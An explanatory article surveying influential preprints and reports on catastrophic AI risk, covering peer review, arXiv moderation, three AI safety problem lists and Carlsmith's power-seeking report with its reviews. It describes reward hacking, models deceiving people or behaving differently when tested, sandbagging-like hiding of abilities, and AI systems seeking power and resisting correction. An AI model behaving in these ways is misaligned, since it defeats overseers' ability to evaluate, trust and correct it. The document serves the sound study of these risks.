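# Influential overviews of catastrophic AI risk that circulated as preprints and reports

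## Preprints, reports and peer review in AI research

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause, or help people cause, harm on a very large scale, such as the death of millions. If a terrorist group used an AI system to help design a virus that killed ten million people, that would be a catastrophe, though the world would probably recover. Existential risk is narrower, covering only human extinction and disasters from which humanity could never recover. If AI systems took control of the world's economies and armies and people never regained control, that would be an existential disaster, even if most people survived.

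Some of the most widely cited texts on these risks first appeared outside journals and conferences. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report for a funder about AI systems that seek power. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, posted papers on arXiv, the main preprint server in computer science, and Andrew Critch posted two surveys there. AI 2027, a scenario of the next few years, appeared on its own website.

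A preprint is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review. A report is a long text that an organisation or its authors issue outside journals and conferences. In peer review, experts chosen by a journal, conference or academic press assess a manuscript, and acceptance depends on their assessment. An author can turn a preprint into a journal article or book chapter years later, so the common description of texts on AI risk as "never peer reviewed" needs checking for each text.

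### Review at a conference and at a journal

Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, which sets them apart from most other academics, as Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Everyone Else Does It*, a study built on interviews with 15 researchers. One of the largest conferences in machine learning is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, and NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) sets out the procedure in detail. (These are the rules for 2026; details change from year to year.)

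Authors upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text, plus references and appendices. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers in the same round, bid for the papers they want to read, and the organisers use the bids to assign them. Reviewers don't see the authors' names, and authors never learn who reviewed their paper. Once the reviews are in, authors can reply to each one in up to 10,000 characters, but they cannot revise the paper at this stage. The reviewers then discuss the paper with an area chair, who oversees a group of submissions and, with a senior area chair, makes the first decision to accept or reject it.

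Reviewers are not required to read the appendices, so a report of a hundred pages or more would have to make its whole case in the nine pages of main text.

Under NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), reviewers assess quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality mostly depends on whether theory or experiments support the claims and whether the authors are honest about their work's weaknesses. Ideas too large for a single paper to validate have their own category, but reviewers hold those papers to a high bar for originality and still expect strong support for every claim. According to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026), the main track is for "new and original research". Position papers, which argue for a view and do not report new results, have a separate track. An argument about what AI might do in twenty years would most naturally go there.

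NeurIPS reviews papers on a fixed timetable. According to its *2026 Meeting Dates* (2026), full papers were due on 6 May, authors received reviews on 22 July and decisions on 24 September, about twenty weeks after the deadline. This is somewhat slower than the two to four months given as usual for conferences in *The Paper Review Process*, a set of slides for Harvard's CS290 course.

Journals have no annual deadline, and they can send a paper back for more work. Reviewers for the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) consider whether others could replicate the work from its description, whether experiments or analysis support all the claims, and whether the paper properly credits earlier work. They also consider whether someone with a background in machine learning, but no special knowledge of the topic, could follow it. They can recommend acceptance, acceptance on condition of a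 precise list of changes, rejection with encouragement to revise and resubmit, or plain rejection. The average time to a decision is around three months, according to JMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though the journal does not guarantee this. An author who has to revise and resubmit will wait much longer.

A sister journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), opened in 2022 with a simpler test. Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, the main question is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims, and the other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. If the evidence falls short, the authors can add more or claim less. Readers benefit when authors claim less, but nobody can make an author tone down a text that skips review.

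*How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (Robertson, 2026) found that TMLR, which aims to be fast, often misses its own targets. Across 4,865 submissions, the median time from the third review to the decision was 45 days, compared with a stated window of about 35. This doesn't include the time the reviews took. The rejection rate was about 28% for both fast and slow decisions.

*Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, points out that the rigour of peer review differs a lot between fields and journals, and that some journals advertise peer review but do almost none. The label "peer reviewed" therefore means little unless the reader knows who reviewed the work.

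### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv began in 1991 and now covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other subjects. Every submission passes a moderator before it goes online, which leads some readers to think that a paper on arXiv has had a kind of light review. It hasn't. The moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects, and arXiv's own help page *Volunteer Moderators* states that they "are not referees". A typical day may involve screening ten papers in about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes up.

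A moderator spends a minute or so checking whether the paper is in the right subject category and whether professional researchers would plausibly want to read it. Moderators can move a paper to another category or reject it, for example because it contains no substantive research or because they spot plagiarism or falsified content. They do not go through the argument in detail or give the authors comments.

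arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists research articles, theses and whole books as typically accepted, and opinion pieces and proposals for future research as typically not accepted. A long essay on the dangers of future AI could fall into either group, depending on how much of it reads as research. Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them.

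Moderators are also short of time. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024 and four times as many as in September 2016. Boboris attributes part of the rise to AI tools that speed up research, and arXiv has responded by limiting how many papers each person can submit. With this many submissions, the checks seem unlikely to become more thorough.

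A report on a funder's website, or a scenario on its authors' own site, does not go through even this filter. The people who issue it decide whether and how to check it.

### How many preprints reach a reviewed venue

Most computer science preprints are eventually published in peer-reviewed journals or conference proceedings, or in other reviewed publications such as books. The best-known estimate comes from *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023), in which Lin, Yu and colleagues looked for published versions of 141,961 computer science preprints that first appeared on arXiv between 2008 and 2017.

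ArXiv's records listed a publication for 28.7% of the preprints. For another 37.0%, the team found a paper with the same title and first author in Crossref or DBLP, two large databases of publications. To find papers whose titles had changed, the team trained a language model to recognise when two titles belong to the same paper, and it matched a further 11.4%. In total, about 77% of the preprints had been published. Nearly half of the published papers appeared in journals, about a third at conferences and a tenth as book chapters.

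So roughly one in four preprints stays a preprint, but this estimate is uncertain. The language model was right only 78% of the time on test data, so the last eleven percentage points of the published share contain a fair amount of error. The sample also includes papers that their authors uploaded after publication, which raises the published share. That share fell over the decade as uploads grew, perhaps partly because the newest papers had had only about two years to find a publisher when the team collected its data in 2019. Zhou and colleagues still cite the 77% figure in 2025, but there is no strong reason to think it holds for papers posted today.

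Papers that stay preprints also tend to get few citations. In the same data, the median published preprint had ten citations and the median unpublished one had one, while 37% of the unpublished ones had none. Lin and colleagues mention an exception, ADADELTA, a 2012 paper on a method for training neural networks, which collected over 3,000 citations although it appeared only on arXiv. The well-known texts on AI risk are also exceptions, so they are a poor guide to preprints in general, and vice versa.

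Heavily read texts attract a different kind of scrutiny, post-publication criticism, which appears in blogs, forums or journals and can work quickly. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes a 2023 preprint that announced a room-temperature superconductor. Other groups tried to replicate the result, and within a couple of weeks new preprints appeared to have debunked the claim. But the same article estimates that the vast majority of preprints get no meaningful vetting. People criticize texts they already find important or annoying, and nobody has to answer the criticism.

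Posting preprints is normal in computer science, where researchers want speed, visibility and proof of who came first, but less common in philosophy and the social sciences. Writing on AI risk draws on all of these fields, so a philosopher and a machine learning researcher can judge the standing of the same arXiv paper differently.

### Finding out what happened to a text

Three different histories tend to get lumped together as "not peer reviewed".

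In the simplest case, nobody was formally responsible for reviewing the text before or after it came out. Colleagues may well have commented on drafts, and the acknowledgements usually thank them, but they could not block publication, and readers rarely learn what they thought.

Other texts have had a commissioned review, in which the author or funder asks experts for an assessment. The experts may know as much as a journal's reviewers would, and they may have more room to write. The funder can also publish the reviews under the reviewers' names, which gives readers more information than an acceptance alone would. But the author or funder picks the reviewers, and can publish the text unchanged even if they all think the argument fails.

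Other texts began as a preprint or report that the author later revised for a journal, a conference or an academic book. Peer review then covers the revised version. For ordinary research articles, most changes between preprint and publication are minor, according to Zhou and colleagues' summary of earlier work. A long report cut to the length of a chapter is likely to change more, and people may keep citing the long version, which no reviewer approved.

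Readers can start to work out which history applies from the paper's abstract page on arXiv, which lists every version with its date. Old versions stay available permanently. According to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*, successive versions may correspond to the submitted, revised, accepted and published stages of a paper, and the title and list of authors can change between versions. Lin and colleagues found one medical imaging paper that had a different title in each of its four versions.

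The abstract page also has fields for a journal reference and a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give articles. An entry in either is good evidence of publication, though it's worth following the link to see what kind of venue it is. An empty field is only weak evidence that a paper is unpublished, because authors have to add these details after publication and many never do. According to arXiv's instructions in *Add Journal Reference*, adding them doesn't create a new version, so the version history won't show the change. Going by the figures of Lin and colleagues, arXiv listed no publication for more than 60% of the preprints that they traced to one.

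The next step is to search for the title and first author on publishers' pages and in databases such as DBLP, and then to check the author's own list of publications, where a chapter published under a new title is most likely to appear. arXiv has no separate field for commissioned reviews, so they appear in the acknowledgements or on the website of whoever paid for them.

If all of this turns up no published version, that does not show that reviewers rejected the text. Lin and colleagues do infer rejection when a preprint's notes mention a submission to a journal or conference where the paper never appeared. Even then the inference is shaky, since the authors may have withdrawn the paper or published it somewhere the databases do not cover. Where there is no such note, the authors may never have submitted the paper anywhere. Some papers are meant only for arXiv, such as those its own administrators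 have written about its history.

Conference rules make the lack of a public review record even harder to interpret. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it discloses a rejection only if the authors opt in within two weeks. During review, authors may post a preprint but should not label it as under review at NeurIPS. Outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether NeurIPS rejected a paper, is still reviewing it or never received it. TMLR is more open, and Robertson could count its rejections from public data. For most other venues, only the authors can settle the question.

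## Problem lists addressed to machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2022

Machine learning researchers mostly work on technical problems that they can test with experiments, and three arXiv papers published between 2016 and 2022 presented the dangers of AI to them as problems of this kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five problems that can cause accidents. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) updated and widened the list. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explicitly linked a similar list to existential risk.

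None of the three papers seems to have gone through peer review. Authors normally cite the published version of their own work if there is one, and these authors kept citing the arXiv versions. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who helped write both the 2016 and the 2021 papers, still cited the first as an arXiv paper five years later. Hendrycks cited the 2021 paper as a preprint in 2022. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with others, cites the 2022 paper as an arXiv paper. The three papers may still have been published later, and these citations don't show whether they were ever submitted anywhere.

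Amodei and colleagues thank nine people for detailed feedback on drafts, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

All three papers mostly survey earlier work and propose new research, so arXiv's computer science section might well reject them under its current rules.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was written by six researchers at Google Brain (then one of Google's AI research groups), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It covers accidents, which are cases where designers have a task in mind but the system they build for it does something harmful and unexpected.

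Machine learning systems usually pursue an objective function, a formula that scores how well they are doing. In reinforcement learning, a system (called an agent) receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to act in ways that earn more of it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

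| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out other things people care about | It knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | It covers up a mess so that it can't see it |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want is too expensive to do often | It can't ask about every item, and throws away someone's phone |
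| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes dangerous trials | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Real conditions differ from those in training | It uses harsh factory cleaning products in an office |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot whenever it sees no mess, it can earn full reward by closing its eyes. If they reward it for every mess it cleans up, it can earn more by making messes. They might also notice that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach. If they then reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists call this last pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks success under normal conditions stops doing so once somebody optimizes for it.

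*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that the same few causes produce loopholes in very different systems, so it is worth looking for general remedies rather than only choosing better objectives for each system. Agents see only part of the world, and more complicated agents have more bugs to exploit. Objectives that rely on learned concepts inherit the errors in those concepts. Some objectives create feedback loops, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular. Any reward also has to be computed in a physical device, such as a sensor or a chip, which a capable enough agent could tamper with.

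"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested ten tentative remedies for reward hacking. Designers could cap the reward, which would remove the appeal of extreme strategies but wouldn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. They could make the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly and a human would rate badly. They could also plant a loophole as a trip wire and shut down any agent that used it, though a clever agent might recognise the trap. The paper proposed testing agents in simulated worlds where they can distort their own perception, to see which training methods keep them working on the real task.

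"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" said very little about catastrophe. Its discussion of reward hacking went no further than noting that an agent rewarded by a human has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper brought up superintelligent AI mainly to set it aside, saying that talk of extreme scenarios "can lead to unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It placed the academics and non-profits who worried about superintelligence in a "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical than its own. It described small accidents as a concrete threat and the risk of larger ones as harder to gauge.

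This probably suited the audience. Conn (2016) interviewed Dario Amodei for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In the interview, *Transcript*, Conn described watching four White House events on AI that summer, where researchers kept insisting that the talks should deal only with short-term issues.

Later researchers used the list to organise the field. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and builds its own discussion of AI safety around the five problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) treats them as a commonly cited taxonomy and compares three of them with real cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks miss. Amodei later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* lists the original paper among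 the founders' earlier joint work. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, one recalled it as seemingly the first mainstream paper on AI safety.

Reward hacking remains unsolved. The best examples in 2016 came from video games and thought experiments, but developers in 2026 still catch large language models gaming the tests used to grade them.

### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

By 2021 language models had grown enormously, and Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a post announcing the new paper, gave the dangers of such large models as a reason for a new roadmap. Hendrycks was then at Berkeley, and the co-authors came from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. They set out twelve problems in four areas:

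- Robustness, or withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks.
- Monitoring, which includes detecting misuse, finding hidden functions in a model, and getting models to report honestly how sure they are.
- Alignment, or giving systems objectives that reflect human values and that they can pursue safely.
- Systemic safety, which covers the world around the system, for example by using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks or to help political leaders make better decisions in a crisis.

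Hendrycks and colleagues gave several reasons to start safety work early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Competition can also push companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. They did not think expert review was enough to establish that a safety method works. They noted that Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, a result about colouring maps, passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw.

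One of the new problems was that models can acquire dangerous abilities without their developers noticing. An early model trained on images of handwritten digits could do little except classify them, but larger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly taught them. After the release of a model that connects images and text, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to their requests produced much better pictures. Developers can miss the ability to give instructions for building a bomb in the same way they missed this harmless one.

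Evaluating a model gets harder if it behaves differently when observed. The paper mentions simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when tested, and Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only during tests. A model that learns to maximize human approval might similarly learn to deceive people, without malice, because deception earns approval.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposed that large research groups scan their models for hazardous abilities, using a set of tests that they keep updating. Researchers could check the scans by hiding a known function in a model and seeing whether they find it. They could also train a model to forget a dangerous ability, though they might struggle to tell whether the ability was gone or only hidden. Leading developers now routinely test new models for dangerous abilities before release, but models that recognise when they are being tested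 have made this harder.

The list also included reward hacking, under the name "proxy gaming". In the best example, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues connected the problem to robustness. If one neural network scores another's behaviour, the second can raise its score by exploiting errors in the first, much as an attacker would, so methods for resisting attackers should also make scores harder to game.

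"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is somewhat more open about catastrophe than its predecessor, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It defines its field as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks" and discusses Chernobyl and the close calls of the Cold War, but it does not use the term "existential risk". The most direct passage is in an appendix, which grades each problem by how much progress on it would reduce the risk of disaster. Five of the twelve problems, including proxy gaming and hidden functions, got the top grade, meaning that solving them would directly reduce the risk of the "more plausible permanent catastrophes".

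In a later post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the paper was written for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Hendrycks also wrote, in a comment for an AI alignment newsletter, that more than a third of machine learning researchers should work on safety, which would require thousands of people with no prior interest in the subject. Leaving out the most alarming argument makes sense as a way to recruit them, but a reader could finish the main text without learning how much of the concern behind it was about permanent catastrophe.

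Later papers took up the four areas. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses them as its key approaches to making AI safe and secure. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes both this list and the 2016 list, and notes that the newer one takes a broader view of safety.

### *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*

Nine months after the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika released "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", which described eight "speculative hazards" related to existential risk. People could use AI to build weapons, or hand over so much work to machines that they lose the ability to govern themselves. Persuasive AI could degrade public reasoning, and a small group could use AI to lock in its own values. AI systems could also pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, develop unexpected abilities or goals, deceive people, or seek power.

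An appendix matches these hazards with twelve research problems in the same four areas as the 2021 paper. Most of the problems come from that paper, including resisting attacks and building systems that can do moral philosophy. The appendix also lists two separate problems that the 2021 paper mentioned only in passing: training models to avoid power and getting AI systems to cooperate.

Hendrycks and Mazeika were careful about probabilities. They wrote that many people think existential risk from AI is unlikely, and mentioned estimates in the single digits, in per cent, for the next century. One of their sources was Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. To make the discussion more precise, they borrowed tools from safety engineering, including "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, its number of nines is

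*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A success rate of 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If an existential catastrophe has the same small chance of happening in every period, an extra nine also makes civilization last ten times as long on average. Going from three nines to four is therefore worth a great deal, even though it raises the success rate by only 0.09 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that the constant chance is a simplification, and it's a big one for a technology that changes every few months.

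Another borrowed formula is less useful. It multiplies the hazard by people's exposure and vulnerability to it, then divides by their ability to cope. Since nobody can recover from an existential catastrophe, the paper concludes that the risk is infinite. But the paper uses the multiplication sign only to indicate that the factors interact, so the formula can't support a calculation. Taken literally, it would make every existential risk infinite, however unlikely, and wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

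The paper's running example is anomaly detection, or flagging inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has seen before. A good detector could warn operators early of a new danger or trigger a cautious fallback. It might catch somebody using a model for weapons research, or an AI system that had begun to exploit its objective. The paper rates the problem as highly important and moderately neglected.

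They then asked whether work on anomaly detection makes AI safer or just more capable. Models that classify images more accurately on ImageNet, a standard test, also tend to be better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore raise a safety score by building a more capable model, which other people were already doing and which could bring new dangers. They plotted accuracy and anomaly detection scores for several models and showed that some methods improve anomaly detection without adding much accuracy. They recommended that safety researchers report both scores and favour such methods.

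Some researchers would object that they need more capable models to study the dangers of capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that the rest of the field would supply those models anyway. The strength of this reply depends on how well safety and capability can be separated in practice. Their examples suggest that this is often hard. For instance, training a language model on what users prefer, which may look like safety work, also tends to make the model more capable because users prefer smarter models.

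"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" ends with "x-risk sheets", 15-item questionnaires on which researchers assess how their own work affects existential risk. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika filled out example sheets for five papers. On the sheet for an anomaly detection method they had developed with Thomas Dietterich, they listed better detection of misuse as a benefit and possible use by totalitarian governments as a drawback. The sheets make researchers think about side effects, but the researchers grade themselves, and nobody else has to check the answers.

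There is less evidence of the paper's influence than there is for the other two. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites it, but that mostly shows continuity in Hendrycks's own work. Monitoring, at least, has become a practical concern. Developers now watch their AI agents for unusual behaviour, though they often use other language models rather than the image-based detectors plotted in the paper.

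### What conference authors thought of introductory texts

Hendrycks had assumed that many machine learning researchers would not be receptive to talk of existential risk. A small pilot study at the end of 2022 gives this some support. Vael Gates ran it with Collin Burns to learn which written pieces and talks such researchers like, and described it in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates 2022). Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51% of them reported five to six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

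Gates and Burns randomly selected authors of 2021 papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 of them went through eight introductions to AI safety. For each one, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Combining the three ratings, Gates and Burns gave this order, from most to least preferred:

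1. Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" (the start of a series of blog posts)
2. Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" (a talk)
3. Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns"
4. John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment"
5. Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine"
6. Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" (a talk)
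7. Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning"
8. Joseph Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" (a talk)

In their comments, participants complained about philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and to read realistic, non-speculative writing backed by empirical evidence. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano had all helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Steinhardt's posts ranked first on all three questions.

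The exact order is not very reliable. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4 for how much participants liked each piece, and a reader calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. That figure is rough because the reader treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people rated both pieces. The two ends of the list are more consistent. Carlsmith came last for liking and informativeness, and tied for last with Cotra for agreement.

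Everyone also received the pieces in the same order. Carlsmith's came soon after Steinhardt's and was the first to argue at length that advanced AI is a serious danger, so it may have drawn participants' objections to the whole idea. Participants received the first 37 minutes of a talk, as a video or a transcript, instead of Carlsmith's long report, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have judged the full argument.

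Participants could see the authors' names, so some of the complaints may have been about the authors themselves. Gates's talk came second in a study that Gates ran, and participants had not yet been paid. Discussing the study on the forum LessWrong, Gates doubted that this had changed much, since participants seemed happy to criticise.

A bigger problem is that the pieces differed in their claims as well as their presentation. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a researcher could agree with all of them and still think the danger isn't real. The study did not measure whether anyone had changed their mind. Some readers on LessWrong thought uncontroversial material could lead people to consider the harder arguments later. Another worried about choosing arguments because they persuade rather than because they are true.

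One commenter asked how *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* would have done. Neither it nor the other two problem lists were among the eight, so the study supports their approach only indirectly.

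## Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and its commissioned reviews

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report of about fifty pages, as an employee of Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI. He made it public in April 2021 and posted it to arXiv in June 2022. He also summarised it in a talk, which the conference authors ranked last.

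Power-seeking here means that an AI system gains resources or influence that its developers did not intend it to have. Others had argued for years that this could end in disaster. Carlsmith aimed to break the argument into premises and give each one a probability, so that people who disagreed could say where. He also tried not to rely on some assumptions common in earlier writing, such as extremely fast progress or a single AI system taking over the world.

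### The argument in six steps

People who worry about AI often point out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter. Carlsmith found this analogy suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will design and train the AI systems that might threaten them.

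The argument relies more on instrumental convergence, the idea that a system that plans ahead to reach a goal will usually do better with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off, almost whatever the goal is. If this is right, a system with a faulty goal has a reason to resist the people trying to correct it, unlike radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist.

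Carlsmith limited the argument to what he called APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are accurate enough to predict what would follow from gaining power over people.

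In the table below, each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column gives the product so far.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
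| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The report discusses timelines only briefly. The 65% estimate came from other work at Open Philanthropy, expert opinion and Carlsmith's own judgement. After five more years of progress, it looks low. Raising it to 100% and keeping the other five numbers unchanged would give an overall probability of about 8%.

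Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build AI systems with planning and strategic awareness at 80%, if building them became feasible. He expected these abilities to be useful for many jobs, and thought they might emerge in sophisticated systems even if nobody wanted them. The other 20% covers a world in which companies do the same work with collections of narrow, specialised systems.

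Carlsmith was least sure about how difficult alignment would be. Developers search for a system that behaves well on whatever they measure, and they do not directly control or understand the goals it ends up with. But they only need a system that won't seek power in the situations it will actually meet, not one that would never seek power under any circumstances. Training hard against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that, and ordinary testing should catch many bad systems, unless the systems are good at pretending to behave well.

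Carlsmith expected "warning shots" before AI caused a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. In these, weaker systems would lie to people, break out of test environments or take resources without permission. He gave several reasons why such warnings might not be enough. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems also hide their behaviour better, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. And some companies or governments may ignore the warnings, much as climate change is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. AI systems have since behaved in these ways, mostly in tests, and developers have gone on to build more capable ones.

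Even so, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that people would stop a trillion-dollar failure from becoming total. A power-seeking system still has to get past cybersecurity, find computing resources and, for many purposes, persuade or pay humans to help. People would also react to failures, as they did to nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the US to build far less nuclear power than they might have, arguably too little. The prospects look worse if AI capabilities improve very quickly, or if safe systems are so much more expensive than risky ones that cautious developers fall behind.

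The final premise is mostly a question of ethics, and Carlsmith admitted he had not thought about it much. AI systems that took over might conceivably do something good with the future. He doubted that intelligence alone would make them do so, because a program designed to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it gets smarter.

Carlsmith heavily qualified his 5% estimate. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. The total also leaves out power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises, for which he would have added a percentage point or two. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than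 10%, but he gave no new figures for the individual premises.

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report. Carlsmith published most of the reviews, with some replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a post he updated until October 2023. Ten reviewers gave their names. Two others, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous, and an academic economist declined to make a review public in that format.

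The reviewers filled in a questionnaire, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which asked for rough probabilities and comments on each stage of the argument. They sent their answers to Open Philanthropy, which planned to pass them to Carlsmith to improve the next version. They could also send Open Philanthropy private comments. Some reviewers were academic philosophers, including Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. Others worked on AI safety, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*.

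| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | over 77% | Society would waste any warning; too many steps bias the total downwards |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | AI will come much sooner, and useful warnings may never come |
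| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | Too much on avoiding disaster, too little on what a safe world would require |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Neglects aligned AIs as a counterweight, and people giving AIs power voluntarily |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Treats decisions to deploy as too rational |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | High-impact failures are easier to avoid |
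| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | AI will take longer, and building it will require understanding its goals |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | AI will take longer, and people could correct failures fairly easily |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Doubts instrumental convergence as stated |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Wants a positive case for instrumental convergence; doubts that a loss of power would be permanent |

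Nate Soares gave off-the-cuff figures for the six premises in his written comments, and his overall figure is a separate estimate. The anonymous engineer gave an overall figure of 2%, and the computer scientist gave one of less than 0.001%.

Thorstad's total is about one in five million, and Soares's is more than three million times as large. Soares and Thorstad were fairly close on timelines, and Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be possible by 2070. Most of the gap between Thorstad's total and Carlsmith's comes from Thorstad's estimates of 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment. Replacing both with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total to about 0.7%.

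Thorstad later addressed the missing argument in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals will tend to seek power. Thorstad finds that their theorems fall short of what the argument for catastrophe needs. If that is right, it mostly weakens the premise about how difficult alignment is. It doesn't show that AI systems won't seek power, and experiments with real systems can now provide evidence that was not available in 2021.

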